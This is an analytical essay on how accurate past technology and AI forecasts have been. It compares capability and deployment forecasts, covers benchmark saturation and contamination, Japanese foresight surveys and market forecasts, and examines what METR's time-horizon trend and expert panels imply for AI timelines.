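The 65 per cent figure averages scores for very different things. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score for money combined companies' revenue, which had grown faster than the scenario predicted, with their valuations, which had grown more slowly. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low mainly because the authors had changed their estimate of how large that effect was to begin with. The average is therefore not a precise measure of the pace of progress, but it seems fairly clear that events moved more slowly than the scenario predicted in its first year.

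Another well-known essay, "Situational Awareness" (2024), forecast that AI would match humans in general ability by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade. Being on track is only weak evidence that a forecast about 2027 will prove right, since a trend can hold for two years and then break.

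### Tests that expire

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easy to check only while the benchmark remains a valid measure. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix faults in real software by running tests on their fixes. "AI 2027" forecast a score of 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, and the best published scores that summer were about 75. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

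A forecast of the score at the end of 2026 could now be checked against the actual score, but that score could overstate or understate AI's abilities. It may be too high if a model has memorised the answers. If a tenth of the tests reject correct work, a perfect programmer who had never seen them would score only 90 per cent. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the effect of the benchmark's faults as well as AI's abilities.

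As scores approach a benchmark's maximum, forecasts have less room to be too high. By mid-2023 the best score on MMLU had reached 86 per cent, so a forecast of 100 per cent for 2025 could be at most 14 points too high unless scores fell. In 2021, when scores were in the 40s, much larger errors were possible. Forecasts for distant years can therefore look more accurate than those for the years of rapid change, which makes the later rounds of Steinhardt's contest a poor measure of how accuracy declines over longer horizons.

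Written scenarios have no maximum score, but someone has to judge how well they match what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel is asked whether slow, moderate or rapid progress will best match reality by 2030. In the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that it had reported the result as a 28 per cent chance of slow progress, rather than a 28 per cent chance that the slow scenario would be the best match. The institute agreed to correct this. The difference will matter when the question is resolved, because a scenario can be the best match of the three even if most of its details are wrong.

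### Distance, subject or period

Several AI forecasts from different periods looked about one year ahead, yet their errors differ greatly. The record does not contain a clean test of how accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead.

| Forecast made | Subject | Result compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | MATH and MMLU, June 2022 | Far higher |
| Summer 2022 | The same, June 2023 | About as expected by the best forecasters |
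| Winter 2024–25 | Five benchmarks, end of 2025 | About as expected |
| 2026 | Another Millennium problem by year end | Happened, at 10% |

How far ahead the forecasts looked can't explain these differences. Among forecasts looking about one year ahead, when the forecast was made and what it was about seem to have mattered more. For longer forecasts, the effects of date and subject are hard to separate from the effect of distance, because the forecasts that were decades too early come from the 1950s and 1960s, while those from 2016 and later that have come due have had only a few years to go wrong.

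Even within the same period, the direction of forecasting errors varies by subject. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, studied a Metaculus tournament on AI that offered money for accuracy. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In the 2025 survey, however, people underestimated revenue. A fixed correction, such as always raising benchmark forecasts and lowering economic ones, would have failed within a few years.

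The change from early optimism to later caution probably has several causes. Simon and his colleagues were forecasting broad abilities from a handful of programs that worked on small problems, and they had no measured trend to show how far there was to go. Benchmark forecasters predict scores on narrow tests that can be marked automatically. Labs can work directly towards higher scores on these tests, so the scores can improve quickly even if broader ability lags.

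Resources also changed, with computing getting cheaper while datasets and funding grew at the same time. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers estimated that progress over the previous decade would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen only half as much. Someone who projected the next score from the last few, without accounting for the next model's larger size, would have predicted too low a score.

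Scores on a new test also tend to rise slowly, then very fast, then slowly again. On the steep part, a modest error in timing produces a large error in the predicted score. MATH scores rose from 7 to 50 per cent in less than a year, so a forecaster who had the shape of the curve right but placed it a year late could have missed by about 40 points. The same timing error near the top or bottom of the curve would have led to a miss of only a few points.

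Finally, forecasters react to their latest surprise. After decades of failed promises, the safe forecast was that advanced AI was far away. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* finds that machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most others underestimated language models in 2022 and 2023. Those who adjusted predicted 2025 benchmark results well, but some forecasts, including "AI 2027", overestimated progress. Then in 2026 AI improved at mathematics faster than almost anyone expected. Each correction was sensible given the previous error, but the size of that error was a poor guide to the next one.

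## Predicting what a technology can do and predicting how widely it is used

Most of the AI forecasts that have come due were about capability. Kott and Perconti's military study was also about capability, since it scored readiness instead of adoption. But companies and governments often need to know when people will use a technology, which can be decades after it first works. If deployment forecasts lose accuracy faster than capability forecasts, a forecast of when AI will affect the economy deserves less trust than an equally distant forecast of what AI will be able to do.

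Wise made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast, using American predictions from 1890 to 1940. He found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical change. Accuracy was at best weakly related to forecasters' general technical knowledge and unrelated to their knowledge of the particular subject. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

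Part of the gap may exist because a technology usually has to arrive before it can have an effect, so a prediction about an effect has more ways to fail. Suppose 50 per cent of the predicted technologies arrive, and 80 per cent of those have the predicted effect. Then 50 per cent of the technical predictions will be right, but only 40 per cent of the predictions about effects, even though the forecasters were better at predicting what a technology would do once it arrived than whether it would arrive.

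A technology's effects also include more than its adoption, so Wise's result is weaker evidence about forecasts of sales or use. Someone in 1910 could have been right that most American families would own a car and wrong that this would make city streets quieter. The result also concerns accuracy across all time horizons combined, so the gap may have been just as wide at 5 years as at 40.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Futurism's Track Record* had the impression that technical progress is easier to predict than its impact on society. The discussion mentions civilian nuclear ships and supersonic airliners. Engineers built both, and both carried passengers, so a forecaster who predicted only that they would exist was right, but neither became a normal way to travel.

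### Two dates for the same technology

For Japan's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (NISTEP, 2005), 2,239 experts predicted two dates for each of 858 topics. The first was for technological realisation, meaning "completion of a technological environment enabling the desired function". The second was for social application, when people could use the technology in products and services. Earlier surveys had assigned each topic to one stage, such as development or widespread use, and asked for a single date.

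The second date is closer to a first sale than to mass adoption, so the gap between the two dates probably understates how long a technology takes to become common. The table gives some examples. For most of these topics, the survey printed the application date and the gap, and subtracting the gap from the application date gives the technical date.

| Topic | Technically possible | In use | Gap |
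|---|---|---|---|
| Spam-free e-mail | About 2009 | 2013 | 4 years |
| Nationwide warning before earthquake waves arrive | 2008 | 2013 | About 5 years |
| Geological disposal of high-level nuclear waste | About 2020 | 2032 | 12.5 years |
| Turning ordinary body cells into stem cells | About 2015 | 2029 | 13.6 years |
| Electricity from ocean heat | About 2014 | 2030 | 16 years |

The dates are less precise than they look because experts chose from periods such as 2011–2015 and 2016–2025, and NISTEP calculated the median year from their choices. The gap of 13.6 years is therefore based on answers that mostly covered five or ten years each.

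The experts expected the delay between technical and application dates to vary. About 60 per cent of the technical dates fell between 2011 and 2015, while most application dates were spread from 2011 to 2030. In life science, every topic had a delay of at least five years, and 70 per cent had delays of ten years or more. In information and communications, almost 20 per cent of the delays were under five years and about 10 per cent were ten years or more.

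The experts also expected longer delays for technologies that were further away. Yokota, Yokoo and Kuwahara (2005), who worked on the survey, reported gaps of roughly 5 to 8 years for topics expected to be possible by 2015, and 8 to 12 years for later ones. But many of the later topics were in life science and energy, where products need long trials or expensive plants, so the longer delays may have more to do with those subjects than with how far away the technologies were.

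Nobody seems to have checked either set of dates systematically. The Institute for Future Engineering's latest check, reported in 2023, covered surveys that were at least 20 years old, so it stopped at the 2001 survey. The usual way of judging the surveys would not show how accurate the dates were anyway. According to Yokoo, the judges of the first five surveys did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it was sometimes hard to say exactly when a topic had come true.

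A few topics are easy to check. Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned mouse body cells into stem cells in 2006 and human cells in 2007, eight or nine years before the experts' technical date. Japan's weather agency began sending earthquake warnings to the public in October 2007, before the technical date and about six years before the application date. Spam, by contrast, has still not been eliminated. These examples show that both dates could be badly wrong, but they are too few to show which was less accurate.

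In later surveys, experts pushed back the expected dates for some applications. In 1992, they expected the practical disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste by 2009. By 2005, the date for geological disposal was 2032, 23 years later than the forecast made 13 years earlier. The date for large amorphous solar cells with an efficiency above 20 per cent moved from 2004 to 2020. The wording and the stage may not match exactly between surveys, but that doesn't fully explain shifts this large. Yokoo attributes the missed waste forecast to a social problem and the missed solar forecast to technical difficulty.

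### Forecasts of new markets

Business forecasters have often predicted deployment directly by forecasting a new product's sales. The marketing professor Steven Schnaars reviewed many such forecasts for his book *Megamistakes* (1989). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, he surveyed dozens of studies, including Kahn and Wiener's, and warned forecasters against "falling in love with the underlying technology". *back to the future again*, a commentary on the book, reports his estimate that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets appear, and his observation that transistors, video recorders, microwave ovens and fax machines took decades to reach a mass audience.

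One of his examples of a failed forecast is the computerphone, a desk telephone combined with a personal computer. Firms were already selling reasonably priced models in 1984, so the capability existed. *quote dump for megamistakes*, a collection of passages from the book, says forecasters expected a market of $1 billion a year within a few years, but it never appeared. Decades later, people bought enormous numbers of phones that were also computers. A generous judge could say the forecasters had the right idea, but an investor who believed them in 1984 would have lost money.

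Market forecasts have done much better over short periods in established industries. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80 per cent of the magazine's outlooks correctly predicted an industry's general direction for the coming year. In all five industries it examined, the magazine's specific forecasts were also more accurate on average than a naive method. The shorter time span and the use of established industries could both explain why these forecasts did better than those for Schnaars's growth markets. An industry with existing customers seldom disappears within a year, but a new product may never attract customers at all.

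In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) checked another set of forecasts by market size. In 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked ten technologies a year that it expected would soon profoundly change the economy and everyday life. Using market research reports, Funk could estimate sales for 33 of the 40, mostly for 2015. Of those, only four had sales above $10 billion, and 14 had sales below $100 million.

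His listing of the technologies makes it possible to compare the four years.

| Year picked | Years until 2015 | Technologies measured | Over $1 billion | Over $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2003 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2004 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2005 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The 2001 picks had longer to grow, which may explain part of their lead. But four extra years are unlikely to have raised the share with billion-dollar markets from none to two-thirds, and the 2004 picks did better than those from 2003 despite having less time. Which technologies the magazine chose probably mattered more. Funk notes that researchers had worked on three of the 2001 picks, including biometrics, for more than 30 years.

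Sales are an imperfect measure of impact. Cell-phone viruses, one of the picks, could have disrupted the economy without anyone selling them. Two of the four large markets also depend on generous matches, because Funk counted big data as data mining and smart grids as power grid control. On the other hand, he excluded universal translation and Bayesian machine learning because he found no matching market reports. He put natural language processing at $1 billion to $5 billion, but that field later produced ChatGPT, so the same check would produce a different result today.

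Funk also lists eight technologies that the magazine missed and that had sales above $10 billion by 2015. Smartphones were the largest at $400 billion, followed by cloud computing at $175 billion. He found these by looking for recent successes in the business press, which makes the omissions look more obvious than they were. He dates smartphones from the iPhone in 2007, although companies were selling them before 2003. Funk thinks the magazine missed these products because it paid too much attention to university science.

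Funk contrasts the magazine's poor result with Kahn and Wiener's better one, but the comparison mixes deployment with capability. Albright's judges asked whether each innovation Kahn and Wiener forecast had happened, and a single working system might have been enough to count. Funk counted a prediction as a success only if the technology reached billions of dollars in sales. Some of the magazine's failures, such as nanowires, might have passed the easier test.

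### Too much energy, too little solar

Forecasts of how much people will use a technology can be far off even when it has been in use for decades. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed long-range forecasts of American energy use. Most forecasts from the 1970s were much too high for 2000, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. Many forecasters had assumed that demand would keep growing as it had before the oil crisis, but higher prices and new efficiency rules changed what people bought and how they used it.

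By contrast, the International Energy Agency underestimated how quickly solar power would spread. For years, the main scenarios in its annual outlook showed new installations levelling off or growing slowly, while actual installations kept rising fast. The agency presents these as scenarios based on government policies, not as predictions. That is a fair defence of the early scenarios but a weaker reason to trust the later ones, because similar policy support had already lowered costs and brought in more buyers.

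Deployment forecasts can be too low as well as too high. Energy demand was lower than forecast and solar installations were higher, although both forecasts concerned physical equipment that lasts for decades. A forecaster who responded to the first error by lowering every forecast would have made the second error larger.

### AI that works and AI in use

Driverless cars show how long widespread use can lag behind a technical capability. In 2007, six cars with nobody on board finished a course through mock city traffic on a closed air base, in a race organised by the US military's research agency. In 2020, Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix, where conditions were favourable. By May 2025 it had about 1,500 cars in a country with well over 250 million vehicles, which is still a long way from widespread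 use.

Forecasts from the late 2010s often failed to separate what a technology could do from how widely it would be used. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Rodney Brooks, whose scorecard began in 2018, separated the two and expected a slow expansion. He correctly predicted that a driverless taxi service would not operate in ten major American cities before 2025, and he also predicted that one would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest before 2028.

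Brooks's record is good evidence that enthusiasts expected deployment too soon, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict when deployment will happen. A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year can fail only if it happens before then. His forecasts that something will happen by a certain year are harder tests, because they can fail if it happens late.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but allowed that it might take ten. Within those five years, researchers reported programs that matched specialists at finding particular conditions in particular kinds of image. But in 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton said that year that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been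 wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His remark contains both a capability forecast and advice that depends on deployment. The forecast was partly right for narrow tasks. For the advice to be sound, hospitals also had to buy the programs, regulators had to approve them, insurers had to pay for them and someone had to take responsibility for mistakes. Radiologists also do other work, such as talking to other doctors and performing procedures. Even if the capability forecast had been exactly right, it would have been a poor reason to stop training people for a career of 30 years or more.

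In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. In April Microsoft's chief executive put the share in parts of his own company's code at 20 to 30 per cent. In October Amodei said the 90 per cent figure was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Whether the 90 per cent forecast came true therefore depends on whose code one counts. A company that builds the models can put a new capability to use within a few weeks, while a bank with old software and strict security rules may take years. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much human work remains, because people may still decide what to build and check the result.

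Chatbots spread much faster. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022. People could try it free in a web browser, without new equipment or a regulator's permission, and most mistakes did them little harm. AI companies' revenue in 2025 also exceeded the AI Digest survey's forecast, so AI deployment is not always slower than people expect.

These cases are too few and too famous to show how quickly forecasts lose accuracy over longer horizons. But they suggest that, in judging a deployment forecast, it matters whether one person can start using the technology alone or many organisations have to change first.

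### What comes between capability and use

Once a technology works, someone has to make it cheap and reliable enough to sell, and people have to want it. Buyers may need other equipment, trained staff or new ways of working. Regulators may have to approve it, and courts or insurers may have to settle who pays when it fails. These steps can take different amounts of time, and they don't all have to happen in order.

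Several of these obstacles caused forecasts in the Japanese surveys to fail. Yokoo's examples of topics from 1992 that had not come true by their forecast dates include a method of making very fine chip patterns, which failed because of cost, and a highly sensitive measuring instrument that too few people needed. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall, but social problems and lack of demand accounted for a relatively large share in the first two surveys, which had many topics with social aspects. Yokota and colleagues report that the experts in 2005 expected changes in regulation to be more useful for putting technologies into use than for developing them.

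Forecasters can easily expect deployment too early when it depends on several conditions. Suppose a product needs a low enough price, official approval and a network of repair shops, and each has an even chance of being in place by 2035. If the three are independent, the chance that all will be in place by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. A forecaster whose median date for each condition is 2035 may easily give the same date for the product. The chance is higher if the conditions tend to be met together, but it can't be more than one in two.

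Legislation also makes it hard to predict how widely a technology will be used. A ban can stop deployment completely without changing what the technology can do, and a subsidy can suddenly speed it up, as happened with solar power. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* thought there was no good way to predict political changes, and imagined a world that had regulated medicine lightly but banned the internet from the start.

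Deployment can also be easier to forecast than capability, because people's needs often change more slowly than the technology that meets them. A forecast of what people will want to do can therefore be right even if it is wrong about how they will do it. The 1971 survey included a worldwide network for booking travel and hotel rooms, and a system for getting data directly from other countries. Yokoo notes that the early surveys described many services people now get through the internet, without mentioning the internet. The experts who named a particular network, ISDN, did worse because another technology replaced it.

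Adoption can also follow a smooth curve once it has begun. In a common model, the share of people who use a product rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. If *s* is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product, the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*) grows by the same factor every year. A forecaster can estimate that factor from a few years of sales, so the best time to forecast adoption is often after the first customers have bought the product.

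Adoption is hard to forecast because it depends on the ceiling, the share of households that will eventually buy the product. Suppose 1 per cent of households have a product and the ratio doubles every year. The table shows how adoption grows if every household will eventually buy it, and if only 20 per cent will.

| Years from now | Every household will buy | One in five will buy |
|---|---|---|
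| Now | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 91% | 20% |

After three years the two forecasts are close enough that errors in the sales data could hide the difference. After ten years, one is more than four times the other. A smooth curve can therefore give good short-range forecasts of use and very poor long-range ones. Forecasters make the opposite error, predicting too little long-range use, when they assume too low a ceiling for a technology that keeps getting cheaper.

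### Being late and being less predictable

Deployment forecasts can be less accurate than capability forecasts even if their accuracy falls no faster the further ahead they are made. They could, for example, be biased, meaning wrong in one direction on average. If products always reached the public six years later than forecast, whether the forecast was for 5 or 20 years ahead, adding six years would correct every forecast. If accuracy fell with distance, errors would vary more at 20 years than at 5, and adding a fixed number of years would not remove that variation.

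The square of the typical error is the bias squared plus the spread squared. In the table, the spread of the capability forecasts grows from two years to six. The other rows add different problems to the same forecasts. In the last two, errors about the delay are assumed to be independent of errors about the capability.

| Forecast | Typical error at 5 years | Typical error at 20 years |
|---|---|---|
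| Capability | 2 years | 6 years |
| Deployment, always six years late on average | 6.3 years | 8.5 years |
| Deployment, with a delay that is uncertain by four years | 4.5 years | 7.2 years |
| Deployment, with uncertainty about the delay growing from two years to eight | 2.8 years | 10 years |

All three kinds of deployment forecast are less accurate than the capability forecast at both distances. But in the second and third rows the error grows by a smaller factor, because the forecasts are already poor at five years. Only in the last row does the error grow by a larger factor than for capability. (Here the 5 and 20 years are the distances to the capability. The deployment date is further away, which gives people another reason to miss it.)

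The evidence supports a difference in average accuracy much more strongly than it supports any one of these rows over the others. Wise found that predictions of effects were worse overall. Forecasts for Schnaars's growth markets and driverless taxis were too optimistic, while those for solar and AI revenue were too pessimistic. This mixture is consistent with Fye and colleagues' finding that early and late errors were evenly balanced among events that happened. Forecasts on one subject may be strongly biased for a decade or more, but no single correction would work for all subjects.

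We don't yet know whether uncertainty about the delay is greater for more distant technologies. The Japanese experts of 2005 expected longer delays for these technologies, and longer delays leave more room for error. But nobody has compared the delays they expected with the actual ones.

Their survey could provide a proper test. Most of the technical dates and many of the application dates have now passed. Judges would need to record the year each topic became possible and the year it came into use, then compare the errors within each field, so that 20-year forecasts in life science are not compared with five-year forecasts in software. They would also have to count the topics that never came true.

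## What the measured decay implies for AI timelines

Forecast accuracy falls with distance into the future, and this loss is measured differently in each kind of evidence. For each kind, the table gives one figure for nearer forecasts and one for more distant ones.

| Evidence | Nearer | More distant | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's predictions | 42% at 10 years | 24% at 20 years | Outside ratings of true or weakly true |
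| Pooled forecasts, 2013 study | 39% at 6–10 years | 14% beyond 10 years | Hits within 30% of the horizon |
| Pooled forecasts, 2018 study | 34% at 10 years | 36% beyond 20 years | The same |
| Japanese surveys, topics dated 1986–90 | 71% at 10–14 years | 59% at 15–19 years | At least partly realised by 1996 |
| Japanese surveys, topics dated 1991–95 | 54% at 15–19 years | 35% at 20–24 years | The same |
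| Border changes (Tetlock) | 0.86 at 5 years | 0.75 at 25 years | Skill at ranking cases, where guessing scores 0.5 |
| Trend in a typical cost record | 3.3 years at 5 years | 8.6 years at 20 years | Timing error |
| Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario | 83% at about 1 year | 56% at about 3 years | Correct, with half credit |

Averaging these rows would be meaningless because they measure different things. To convert a timing error of 8.6 years into a hit rate, someone must choose a tolerance window, and that choice can determine whether accuracy seems to rise or fall as the forecast horizon lengthens. Even the percentages aren't comparable, because the Japanese judges gave credit for technologies that arrived late, while the pooled studies counted most of them as misses. The rows also cover different subjects, so the average would depend on how many rows each subject has.

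An AI timeline is better judged against the row it most resembles. A date from a panel of experts is most like the Japanese surveys and the pooled forecasts, while a date from extending a curve is like the cost record, if the curve measures the right thing.

### Dates from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project has the shortest of the prominent timelines. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather have only AI systems doing its research than have the best human researchers and no AI. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

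For medium-range forecasts, Anthropic's "The AI expectations gap" (October 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the staff who answered a survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults. The 91 per cent is a share of people and can't be read as a probability, because someone who was 55 per cent sure counts the same as someone who was certain.

The longest dates come from the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey in April and May. The milestone was a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

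- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists forecast this indirectly, by giving the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year in which they expected that agreement if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80 per cent and a year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

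News reports usually drop the condition, which matters. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The year with even odds is therefore closer to 2057 than to 2050. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions may not come from the same person.)

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. An AI company could replace its own researchers with a system that it doesn't sell, that costs 50 times as much as a person, or that is still poor at an accountant's job. None of these systems would meet the panel's milestone. A Nobel-level discovery would take only one success in one science. A footnote to the institute's article also describes the institute's own milestone differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. But the definitions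 don't explain the whole gap. AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 would be close to the panel's milestone, and the median expert put the chance of reaching the panel's milestone before 2039 at only about one in five.

### The spread that a date should carry

Suppose one person in 2026 forecasts an event 4 years away and another forecasts an event 24 years away. If they are about as accurate as past forecasters, we can estimate their errors from the record.

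For a typical cost record with 20 past yearly changes, the typical timing error is 2.8 years for forecasts 4 years ahead and 9.9 years for forecasts 24 years ahead. Both figures include the correction for shocks that carry over. If the errors follow a bell curve, half of them are smaller than 0.67 times the typical error.

The pooled databases give hit rates, from which the typical error has to be inferred. The calculation assumes that errors are ratios, so the wait is as likely to be double the forecast as half of it. If 36 per cent of forecasts miss by no more than 30 per cent of the horizon, forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9. If only 14 per cent do, the factor is almost six. The table gives the range in which half of the events should fall.

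| Record used | Forecast of 4 years | Forecast of 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost trends | 2.1 to 5.9 years | 17 to 31 years |
| Pooled forecasts (38% hits at 4 years, 36% at 24) | 2.6 to 6.1 years | 15 to 37 years |
| Pooled forecasts, 2013 study (14% hits) | – | 7 to 78 years |

A forecast of 2030 should therefore have a range of roughly 2028 to 2032, with a 50% chance that the event falls outside it. For a forecast of 2050, the second row gives 2041 to 2063, and the last row gives a range so wide that the central date gives almost no information.

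The median expert on the institute's panel put the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065, so panelists already allow for about as much error as the better of the two pooled records suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the total variation in forecasts. If that holds for this question, the spread across the whole panel is √2 times a typical expert's, which would widen the 26-year range to about 37 years.

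These ranges apply only if the event eventually happens. In the 2018 study, 44 per cent of the events had not happened by the time of the check, so the ranges should extend further on the late side.

Recent AI forecasts suggest a similar spread at very short range. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that a reader would have done well to assume that anything the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as forecast.

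### Extending METR's trend

Many forecasters extend a trend published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR calls this length the model's "time horizon", which is unrelated to how far ahead a forecast looks.

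METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every 196 days over the whole record since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that by November 2026 recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

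The formula for errors in an extended trend is *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*), where *s* is the typical yearly shock, *t* is the distance in years, and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. A record that starts in 2019 contains about seven yearly changes, so *m* is 7.

| Distance | Typical error | Share of squared error from the uncertain trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1*s* | 13% |
| 5 years | 2.9*s* | 42% |
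| 7 years | 3.7*s* | 50% |
| 20 years | 8.8*s* | 74% |

Beyond seven years, the length of the record, most of the squared error comes from not knowing the trend.

Past variation in the pace gives a rough value for *s*. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. With the latest figure included, the rates are 1.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 doublings a year. If the historical rate applied in each year up to 2023, the seven yearly rates have a standard deviation of about 0.6 doublings, and a five-year forecast would typically miss by a factor of about 3.6.

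The error that the formula gives is much too small, because the choice of which trend to extend matters far more. Two trends from METR's data lead to answers that differ by a factor of around 270. Starting from a 40-hour task, five years of doubling every seven months leads to tasks that would take a person about eight working years, while doubling every 3.6 months leads to about 2,000 working years. The formula also assumes random shocks around a constant rate, but the four rates have risen each time. Four independent rates would come out in rising order only one time in 24, so a constant rate is doubtful.

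Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the choice of tasks. When METR added and removed tasks for its January 2026 version, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That version had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed just five of them under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the others take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added longer tasks, but its full title still includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

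Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also levels off somewhere above a week, the length of tasks AI can complete could jump without any unusual progress, while a steep rise in difficulty could make it stall.

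The tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer has to be able to mark them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths derived from METR's trend with internal OpenAI and Google figures for real research work. At 80 per cent reliability, the derived lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is 18 months of progress at the recent pace and three years at the older one. If performance on real work improved at the same rate, the gap would only delay the forecast. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

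Nobody knows what task length would amount to general AI, and METR expects the lengths for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the required length is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, which is about ten doublings, the arrival date is uncertain by three years when task length doubles every 3.6 months and by about six years when it doubles every seven months. The timing error therefore stays fairly small even when the required length is very uncertain, but only while the trend stays fast.

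Even forecasts of the measure itself have gone wrong within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra expected a task length of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too low. The institute's panel began forecasting the year-end task length at 80 per cent reliability on 20 April, when it was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May. At 3.6 months per doubling, the task length would reach eight hours about five months later.

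### Whether past technologies are a fair comparison

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did best in information technology, which includes AI. Their success is one reason to trust AI timelines more than technology forecasts in general, but it supports forecasts of what computing power will cost better than it supports dates for general AI, which depend on what that power can do. Kahn and Wiener could extend a cost trend that was already visible, and later forecasters who used the same trend to describe daily life did badly.

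A second argument is that AI progress follows computing power and money, so it should be as regular as they are. But both can run short. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, attributed the fast recent trend to a shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Such a shift can happen only once. If a company spends 1 per cent of its computing power on this training and quadruples the share each year, the share reaches 64 per cent after three years and can't quadruple again. The post expected the trend to slow in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no clear slowdown so far, and Todd writes that all four drivers of progress he identified in 2025 were still working. One driver can take over from another, but growth in total spending has to slow eventually. Companies plan data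 centres only a few years ahead, so this limit matters little for a forecast of 2028 but a lot for one of 2050.

If AI speeds up AI research, extending past trends will give dates that are too late. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that a combined score for the company's models had been rising by about 15 points a year, and rose by about 29 a year after October 2025. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. On that guess, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

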